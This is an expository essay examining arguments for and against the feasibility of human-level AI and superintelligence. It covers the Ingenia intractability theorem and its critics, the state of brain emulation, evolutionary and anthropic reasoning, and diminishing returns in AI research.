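*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes a case from algebra. Alfred Tarski showed that a mechanical procedure can settle every statement in a certain theory of the real numbers. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin later proved that the work needed grows exponentially with the length of the statement, which can make long statements infeasible to settle in practice.

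Complexity theorists more often rely on indirect evidence. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, you get a list of conditions on a set of true-or-false statements and have to find truth values that meet all of them. With 100 statements there are about 10³⁰ combinations. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Much better methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast on every list.

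A problem is **NP-hard** if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for SAT and many other problems whose answers are easy to check but seem hard to find. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but most computer scientists believe it and therefore call NP-hard problems intractable.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt to apply this to AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Penrose or Bringsjord, they grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that a program with human-level abilities could exist. But they claim to prove that finding one by learning from data is intractable.

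They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method at no cost, including methods not yet invented. Her task, which they call **AI-by-Learning**, is as follows.

*Given* a size limit K and a way of sampling pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, *find* a program of length at most K for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n),

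Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn at random from D, and n is the number of binary digits needed to describe it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. The left-hand side is therefore the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat that probability. δ(n) is the probability that Dr. Ingenia's method succeeds, and is unrelated to the δ in Chalmers's argument.

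δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be *non-negligible*, which means that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. This is a very weak requirement. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a human might show 10 of them in each situation, so random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time.

The proof relies on a second problem, **Perfect-vs-Chance**, which has no special connection with human thought. You can sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, 0 or 1. You also have a size limit k, and a promise that one of two things is true:

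1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly.
2. No program of size at most k predicts y with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The extra term in case 2 shrinks so fast that it hardly matters. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, it equals 1/2¹⁰⁰. The problem is therefore to decide whether a short program can predict y perfectly or no short program can do meaningfully better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, despite the large difference between them.

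Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Give its samples to M, treating each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour", and set K equal to k.
3. M returns a program. Test it on fresh samples to see how often it predicts y correctly.
4. Repeat this many times, though only polynomially many, and keep the most accurate program.
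5. If this program does non-negligibly better than chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

In case 1, a perfect program exists within the size limit, so M should eventually find one that beats chance. In case 2, there is no such program to find. The procedure would therefore give the right answer with high probability in polynomial time. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no such M can exist. They call this result the Ingenia theorem.

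They conclude from it that any system companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They apply the same reasoning to single capacities such as language and perception. Nor, they argue, could engineers avoid the problem by building the mind piece by piece, since a tractable way to assemble the pieces would itself solve the intractable problem. They suggest that when an AI system seems human-like, its users have not tested it rigorously enough.

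The many differences that careful testers have found between AI systems and people are only weak evidence for the theorem. One would expect the same failures if human-like AI were feasible but developers had not built it yet.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argued that van Rooij and colleagues' proof fails because it uses D for two different distributions. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce AI-by-Learning, but in step 2 of the proof it is the distribution given in the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time.

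A learning method might work well on human behaviour but fail on those artificial problems. M would then return useless programs in step 3, and Perfect-vs-Chance would remain unsolved. There would be no contradiction from which to conclude that M cannot exist.

One can save the proof by requiring M to succeed on *every* such distribution, as the technical appendix to the original paper does. But then the theorem is about a machine that can learn practically anything. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. Human-level AI doesn't need to learn all of them, since humans can't.

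Guerzhoy also showed that the proof would establish too much. It would rule out learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection that researchers use to test image recognition, as intractable, yet neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. This follows because the proof does not depend on any fact about human behaviour, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" throughout.

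Guerzhoy's simpler example is the task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This is plainly easy for images of any size, yet the same proof would imply that it is intractable. The example avoids a possible objection to the ImageNet example, which is that ImageNet is a single task of fixed size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as problems grow.

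He compared the mistake to one that somebody might make about SAT. Although SAT is NP-hard in general, some kinds of SAT problem are easy. In 2-SAT, each condition offers only two options. Suppose that you are planning a dinner with three conditions:

- Ann comes or Bob comes.
- Ann stays away or Bob comes.
- Bob stays away or Carol comes.

If Bob stays away, the first condition requires Ann to come and the second requires her to stay away, which is impossible. So Bob must come, and the third condition then requires Carol to come too. Ann can come or stay away. In 2-SAT, each guess forces a chain of other choices like this, and a computer can follow these chains quickly even with millions of guests. If conditions can have three options, such as "Ann, Bob or Carol comes", ruling out Ann still leaves a choice between Bob and Carol. The choices multiply, and the problem is NP-hard again.

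The fact that learning is intractable in general does not show that learning human behaviour is intractable. Similarly, the fact that SAT is NP-hard does not show that a particular dinner is hard to plan, unless its constraints are shown to belong to a hard class. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a distribution of human chess moves has to reflect the rules of chess, which rules out most distributions in advance. Guerzhoy claimed only that nobody had shown human behaviour to be hard to learn, not that this structure makes it easy.

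The same point undermines the argument from Dr. Ingenia's advantages. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that because they had made her task easier than any real engineer's, the real task must be at least as hard. But they had also made her task harder by requiring her to cope with distributions that no human produces.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues stress that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. He replied that this excludes far too little. It still allows distributions in which "people" routinely produce nonsense, or in which their behaviour is generated by a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse.

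Van Rooij and Guest also criticise AI models on different grounds. According to Radboud University, they compare such models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood what caused them. The comparison is a fair warning to psychologists who want explanations, but it does not support the Ingenia theorem. Tide tables do predict the tides, whereas the theorem is supposed to show that no feasible learning process can predict human behaviour even slightly better than chance.

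### Repairing the proof

Guerzhoy considered ways to repair the argument. The most direct would be to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn, but nobody has such a definition.

Another way to argue for intractability is to look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody could work out the procedure from examples. But people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper to run such algorithms. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down along the way, and if the data omit it, the problem may be hard only because relevant information is hidden. No machine could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but this hardly counts against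 its intelligence. And if people only execute algorithms that are already well known, a machine could learn them from published code.

Any repaired proof would also have to deal with **inductive bias**, the built-in tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. Every method needs one. Suppose you have seen the correct answers, each 0 or 1, for some inputs and have to guess the answer for a new one. Of all the rules that fit what you have seen, exactly half give 0 for the new input and half give 1. If all these rules are equally likely, no method can beat a coin toss. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result, showing that every learning method does equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems.

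Real problems are not spread evenly over all possibilities. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that free lunches exist once a problem has more structure. Convolutional neural networks, for example, look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. This bias suits photographs, where an edge or an eye can appear anywhere, and it helped make ImageNet tractable. A blind search for human-level AI might be hopeless even if a method with the right bias could succeed. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right bias for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

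He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues on one thing, that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. They point out that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice needs a feasible way of carrying it out. This is a reasonable demand of people who say AGI is certain to arrive soon, and it doesn't depend on the Ingenia theorem.

### Hard problems and better guesses

A looser version of the complexity argument concerns performing tasks rather than learning. Many tasks that call for intelligence, such as planning and proving theorems, are NP-hard, so perhaps even a superintelligent machine could do them only slightly better than people. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" Is Not a Technical Term. Hardness Is*, argued that fears about AI rest on an undefined notion of intelligence and that computational hardness is a better basis.

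*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies in detail to the objection from computational complexity. NP-hardness usually concerns a problem's worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly, but people rarely need one that does. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved cases with as many as 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they had found a route by 2007 that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Logistics companies use such methods routinely.

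Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly. They would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours. Human brains presumably face the same mathematical limits as computers, so the limits do not by themselves give either side an advantage. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, had suggested that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear running out of work. In the same passage, he mentioned that programs already played chess and Go at superhuman levels. Gwern notes that both games are computationally hard in the way that was supposed to protect human workers.

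An intelligent agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. Breaking a good code by brute force may be infeasible, but spies have often got around this by stealing the key, bugging the computer or exploiting a mistake in the software.

Complexity theory still matters, and *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes too far in claiming that it has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities. If a task does need an exact answer and takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a machine with a million times more computing power than its rivals could handle problems only about 20 units larger, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the task took n² steps, the same advantage would let it handle problems a thousand times larger. So even AI++ probably could not do some things, such as breaking well-made codes by calculation alone. But AI++, as Chalmers defines it, only has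 to be far more intelligent than people.

Approximation does not answer the Ingenia theorem, however, because van Rooij and colleagues count even a very poor approximation as success. If their proof were sound, better rules of thumb would not help. A critic has to argue, as Guerzhoy does, that van Rooij and colleagues proved the wrong problem to be hard.

### What an impossibility proof would have to show

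*The Infinite Choice Barrier*, a self-published argument on the forum LessWrong, claims to prove that AGI is impossible if AGI means an algorithmic system with "universal cognitive competence". But nobody has shown that humans have universal competence, so even if machines can't have it, they might still match an average person, which is all that Chalmers's first premise requires. To refute that premise, a proof would need a definition of AGI that ordinary people meet and machines provably cannot.

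Van Rooij and colleagues define success as behaving like humans, whereas the argument for superintelligence requires machines at least as capable as humans. A chess program that beats every grandmaster, for example, may choose moves that no human would consider. Even a sound proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people would not rule out machines that do better science than people by other means.

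The proof would have to cover every source of information that developers could use. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia use any method, but she receives only samples of behaviour. Real developers can also let a system learn from experiments or from trial and error, and someone who emulated a brain would start from its physical structure. The theorem would therefore not apply to the emulation argument even if the proof were sound.

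An intractability result describes how difficulty grows as problem size increases without limit, but does not by itself establish the size at which a problem becomes prohibitively difficult. If that size is far larger than any problem humans deal with, the result is no barrier to human-level AI. To rule out human-level AI, a proof would need actual figures for the time and data required at human scale, and it would have to be consistent with the fact that evolution produced human intelligence with limited resources.

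## Whether the brain and its evolution show that the problem can be solved

Proponents answer the claim that human-level AI is too hard by pointing out that nature has already produced human-level intelligence. They build two arguments on this fact. The emulation argument holds that people could copy the brain, and the evolutionary argument holds that people could match what evolution did. The first could succeed even if the second fails, because people may be able to copy the brain even if they could never have discovered its design themselves.

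### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves. His argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

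A machine here is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to. People who reject premise 1 usually think that something nonphysical influences what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way nobody could emulate, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled. On premise 3, the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave just like a person and still have no mind. Their claim does not affect the argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

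Someone who thinks the problem is too hard should dispute premise 2. Chalmers supports it by saying that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can simulate the physics of any machine. This shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. Simulating every molecule in a brain might need more computing power than anyone will ever have, so whether emulation is possible "before long" depends on whether a much coarser simulation would be enough.

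Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, objected that people may not be able to emulate the brain soon if it is complex enough. Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries for this reason. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had suggested in a 2008 roadmap that emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers was a little sceptical of that, but he saw little reason to think that intelligence involves complexity that would defeat centuries of work. Neither side had much evidence then, but there is more now.

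### What neuroscientists have mapped

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) is the most thorough recent survey. It defines "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers does. A *simulation* only has to match a system's outputs, while an *emulation* has to match them by reproducing the causes inside the system. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

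To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a working model that fits both. The wiring map, or *connectome*, shows which neurons connect to which through junctions called synapses. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices under a microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The table combines figures from the survey and its online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

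| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Recorded at once, neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | About half of the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
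| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small local samples |

The fly is still the largest animal whose brain wiring has been completely mapped. In September 2026, researchers published a wiring map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

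Mapping has become much cheaper, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the survey, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that about five years and $100 million would now be enough. He credits a gel that swells brain tissue so that light microscopes can show its connections, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI software that traces neurons more accurately.

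A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, so mapping one at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost about $300 billion. Rich countries could pay that, and the price would probably fall further before anyone tried.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm's nervous system since 1986. Four decades later, models reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but nobody has a validated emulation of the whole animal. This is probably the best evidence for Plotnitsky's view, because the worm has only about 300 neurons.

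Electron microscopes show the shape of a neuron but little of its chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the strength of a synapse and the ease with which a neuron fires depend on molecules that most brain maps omit. Recordings of activity can fill some of the gaps, but different settings of a model may fit the same recordings equally well. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave. Nobody yet knows which of these details an emulation needs.

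Physical limits may also prevent researchers from ever recording the activity of every neuron in a mammal. They can take as long as they need to map a dead brain, but they have to record activity in a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, and then using that knowledge to infer what the neurons in a mapped mammal brain do. They call this inference an unsolved challenge.

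Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The online summary estimates that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second, and some supercomputers are already within a factor of about ten of that. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that researchers in Germany ran a network with 20 billion simulated neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human cortex has. But the network did not copy any particular brain's wiring, since nobody has mapped a human cortex. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said that people can make simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

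A Japanese and American team used databases of cell types and connections to build a more realistic model of the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*). Most of the model's individual connections must be informed guesses, because researchers have mapped so little of the mouse cortex synapse by synapse.

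Some claims about brain emulation go beyond the evidence. In early 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking and grooming itself beside an image of a simulated fly brain. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, asked for agreed criteria for success. Without them, it is hard to say how close anyone is to emulating even a fly.

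Schons expects the first human emulation within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate and describes emulation as a matter of "when, not if". The two forecasts are not independent, because an Allen Institute scientist also helped to write the 2025 survey. People who work on a technology may also be too optimistic about it. I would put more weight on the worm's history than on either forecast when judging whether emulation will arrive within decades. But Chalmers's argument only requires it to arrive within centuries, and nothing in the worm's history suggests that the missing details will stay out of reach for that long.

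### Why emulation stops at human level

A perfect emulation of an average person would be AI in Chalmers's sense, but it would be no more intelligent than that person. Running it faster would let it have the same ideas sooner, but would not make it more intelligent by Chalmers's definition, which separates intelligence from speed.

He expects emulations to help people reach AI+ in other ways. Large groups of fast emulated researchers might find a better method, people might modify an emulated brain to make it more intelligent, or experiments on emulations might reveal how thinking works. All three are plausible, but they are forecasts about research, and the emulation argument doesn't support them. A critic could accept that people will copy the brain and still argue that human intelligence is near a limit, or near a peak from which no easy path leads higher.

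### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.

So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared the development of machine intelligence to that of heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people managed it.

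*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the second, engineers run an artificial version of evolution on computers until it produces intelligence. Both need the extra premise that human-level intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce.

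Intelligence evolved on Earth, but that does not by itself show that it was likely to. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of the planets that have life. Every civilisation would still find that evolution had produced it, because there are no civilisations on the other planets. This is an *observation selection effect*: we can observe the outcome only because intelligence evolved here, so we might have seen the same thing however unlikely it was.

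### How much our existence proves

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA).** You should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, such as all intelligent beings that evolved.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA).** Given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things equal.

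Shulman and Bostrom combine SIA with SSA, and "SIA" below means the combination.

Suppose the universe contains 10¹⁵ planets with life. On the *common* hypothesis, intelligence arises on one in ten of them, which gives 10¹⁴ civilisations. On the *rare* hypothesis, it arises on one in a trillion, which gives 1,000. Suppose also that all civilisations have the same population and see much the same things, and that you think the two hypotheses are equally likely before you consider your own existence.

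Under SSA, you ask what share of observers would see what you see. On both hypotheses, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the share is 100 per cent. Your existence favours neither hypothesis, and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

Under SIA, you also multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies. The odds become

10¹⁴ : 10³ = 100 billion to 1

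in favour of the common hypothesis. Even if you had started out thinking the rare hypothesis a million times more likely, you would end up favouring the common one by 100,000 to 1.

Treating Earth as a planet picked at random gives the same ratio of 100 billion to 1, because such a planet would have a one-in-ten chance of producing intelligence on one hypothesis and a one-in-a-trillion chance on the other. People reason roughly this way when they first hear the evolutionary argument. SIA supports that intuition in this case, but SSA does not.

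The SSA result depends on the universe being large. If there were only 1,000 life-bearing planets, the chance that anyone evolved anywhere would be about one in a billion under the rare hypothesis, so the existence of even one civilisation would be strong evidence against that hypothesis.

Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to SIA. But if you give even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA implies that you should be certain you live in one. Many people would hesitate to conclude so much about the universe just because they exist. Anyone who rejects SIA for this reason needs other evidence that intelligence is not too hard to evolve.

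### Octopuses and crows

Under SSA, people can still learn from features of life on Earth that observers did not need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, since humans would have existed whether or not bats had evolved it. If you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours, finding it on Earth should make you think the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

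The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us, as did crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Since evolution has produced such abilities several times, evolving them from simple nervous systems was probably not extraordinarily hard.

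Shulman noted in a set of slides that this leaves two ways for human intelligence to be a fluke. The step from the intelligence of a crow or octopus to that of a human might be the hard one. No other living animal has made it, though humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche and driving their closest relatives extinct. Or the common ancestor might, by luck, have had an unusually good brain design that could evolve into an intelligent one, and passed it on to all its descendants. Nervous systems may also have been hard to evolve, since Shulman and Bostrom count them among the features that evolved only once on Earth.

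Animal intelligence may also work in a way that cannot grow to human level. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but their methods do not easily extend to other tasks.

### Hard steps

Evolution took over four billion years to produce humans, and Earth will probably stay habitable for only about another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter used this timing to estimate how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. He saw no obvious reason why the time evolution typically needs should be close to the time a planet has, so it could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, intelligence would probably have appeared on Earth long ago. Carter therefore thought it was probably far longer, which would mean that most planets like Earth become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. His reasoning depends on how likely one thought each possibility was beforehand, but it does count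 against intelligence being very easy to evolve.

Carter also found a way to put an upper limit on the number of lucky events. A *hard step* is an evolutionary change that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson explained the model with an example in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take many hours. Among the successful attempts, all the hard locks take about the same time on average, because anyone who would have needed ten hours for one of them is not in the sample. The time left after the last lock also averages about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

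Suppose that *n* hard steps must happen in order and that each has a constant chance of happening in any year. Among planets that complete all of them within a habitable period *T*, the fraction that finish by time *t* is about

(*t* / *T*)ⁿ.

For Earth, *t* is about 4.5 billion years and *T* about 5.6 billion. If there were three hard steps, about 52 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With seven steps, about 21 per cent would have, which agrees with a calculation by Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom report. With 20 steps it is about 1 per cent, and with 100 it is about three in ten billion. Our evolution therefore probably did not require hundreds of hard steps. Hard steps also tend to be spread out in time, so it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

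The model limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A step with odds of one in a trillion would leave the same traces on a successful planet as a step with odds of one in ten. For AI, it matters more which steps were hard. Engineers can skip the origin of life or of complex cells, but if the hard step was the first neuron or the change from an ape's brain to a human's, they may face it too.

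### Running evolution again

Engineers who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would need an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons between them, and raised the figure to 10²⁵ to allow for all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations to simulate one second of activity. Simulating a billion years of evolution within a single year would therefore take

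10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

The estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate a supercomputer would barely reach the bottom of the range after a century.

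Computation for training AI has recently grown faster than that, about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's figures. At that rate it would grow by 15 powers of ten in about 21 years. But Epoch AI's figures imply that developers achieved this mainly by spending about 3.5 times more each year. If they continued for 21 years, they would be spending a few hundred billion times as much as they do now, which is impossible.

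Ajeya Cotra used a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. For one of her benchmarks, the evolution anchor, she assumed that developers would need as much computation as all animal brains performed from the first neurons to the first humans, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's range comes to between 10³⁸ and 10⁵² operations over a year, so her figure is towards the lower end.

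The anchor is often treated as an upper limit on the computation needed. If evolution would reliably produce intelligence again, 10⁴¹ operations should be enough, and a better method might need far fewer. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of the selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could cut the computation by many powers of ten by avoiding such waste, but they could not say whether by five, ten or 25.

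Selection effects weaken the limit, however. The anchor measures the computation in one run that succeeded. If only one run in a trillion succeeds, engineers would need about 10⁵³ operations on average. The anchor also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, since evolution had real ones. A simple artificial environment might be good enough, but nobody has shown this. The anchor also sets no lower limit, so it cannot show that human-level AI is far away.

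### Copying doesn't need luck

Chalmers made the evolutionary argument secondary because of doubts about complexity and selection effects. He added that one sound argument for his first premise is enough. The emulation argument was the better one to keep, because selection effects do not affect it. Even if the human brain was a one-in-a-trillion accident, billions of examples now exist for people to study, and copying one does not require the accident to happen again.

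The evolutionary argument still has some force. Even for people who reject SIA, the evidence from octopuses, crows and timing rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Machine learning has since added another kind of evidence. Engineers have found networks that write fluent text and working computer code, which would be surprising if workable methods for intelligent behaviour were extraordinarily rare. Selection effects do not distort this evidence, because we would exist whether or not the engineers had succeeded. But the caution about octopuses applies here too, since a method that produces some intelligent behaviour may not extend to the rest.

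Neither argument gives much support to forecasts of AI within a few years. Emulation is the safer route to human-level AI, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. The companies that expect to build superintelligence soon are searching for a different design instead of copying the brain, and the brain's existence does not show how long that search will take.

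## Whether AI research runs into diminishing returns

Someone could accept that people will build human-level AI and still doubt that superintelligence will follow. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, so that progress fades while machines are only slightly more intelligent than humans. This objection targets Chalmers's third premise, that AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) will lead to AI++ (superintelligence). Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument.

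### Gains that shrink

The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, that design ability grows at least in proportion to intelligence. Let I(x) be the intelligence of a designer x, and D(x) the intelligence of the best system that x can design. Then whenever a is more intelligent than b,

D(a) / D(b) ≥ I(a) / I(b).

Chalmers described one way this could fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on. The gains multiply, so the total is

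1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

The machines would reach 1.206 times the starting level within five generations and would never reach 1.22. If superintelligence requires 100 times human intelligence, as in Chalmers's illustration, it would never arrive.

Shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling, though. If the first generation of AI brought a 10 per cent gain, and later generations brought a half of that gain, a third of it, a quarter of it and so on, capability would grow without limit, but it would take about 60 billion billion generations to reach 100 times its starting level. Anyone who predicts diminishing returns therefore needs to say how fast the returns diminish.

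The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument was unsound, since a series of increases that get exponentially smaller will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked his definition of the next generation, which requires each system to exceed its maker by a fixed minimum, so the gains add up without limit. This answers the objection to the argument's logic, but it doesn't show that every generation can design a successor that much better than itself. McDermott doubted that too, because he thought every method of improving AI would eventually stop producing gains. Chalmers expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, but he accepted that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis.

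A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers. A superteacher could therefore train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce teachers who are 10 per cent better, and pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. An important difference is that AI designers can also change the pupil's brain, but the parody is still a good reason to ask for evidence that the proportionality thesis is true of AI.

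### Thorstad's five reasons

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that machine intelligence will grow as fast as proponents expect. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human level, but disputes that self-improving systems will then quickly become many times more intelligent than people.

Thorstad begins by placing the burden of proof on proponents. They predict exponential growth, or even hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a finite date, and they need it to last while intelligence increases by several powers of ten. Many things grow this fast for a while and then level off. A model from 1960 implied that the world's population would be infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that sustained explosive growth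 is implausible at the outset and needs correspondingly strong evidence. This demand is fair when people forecast a sudden explosion, but it has less force against Chalmers, whose illustration needs only 49 gains of 10 per cent and allows decades for them.

Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where each catch takes longer because the easy fish go first. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. His main example is semiconductors. By Thorstad's account, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept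 doubling about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, only because chipmakers put far more labour and capital into research. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

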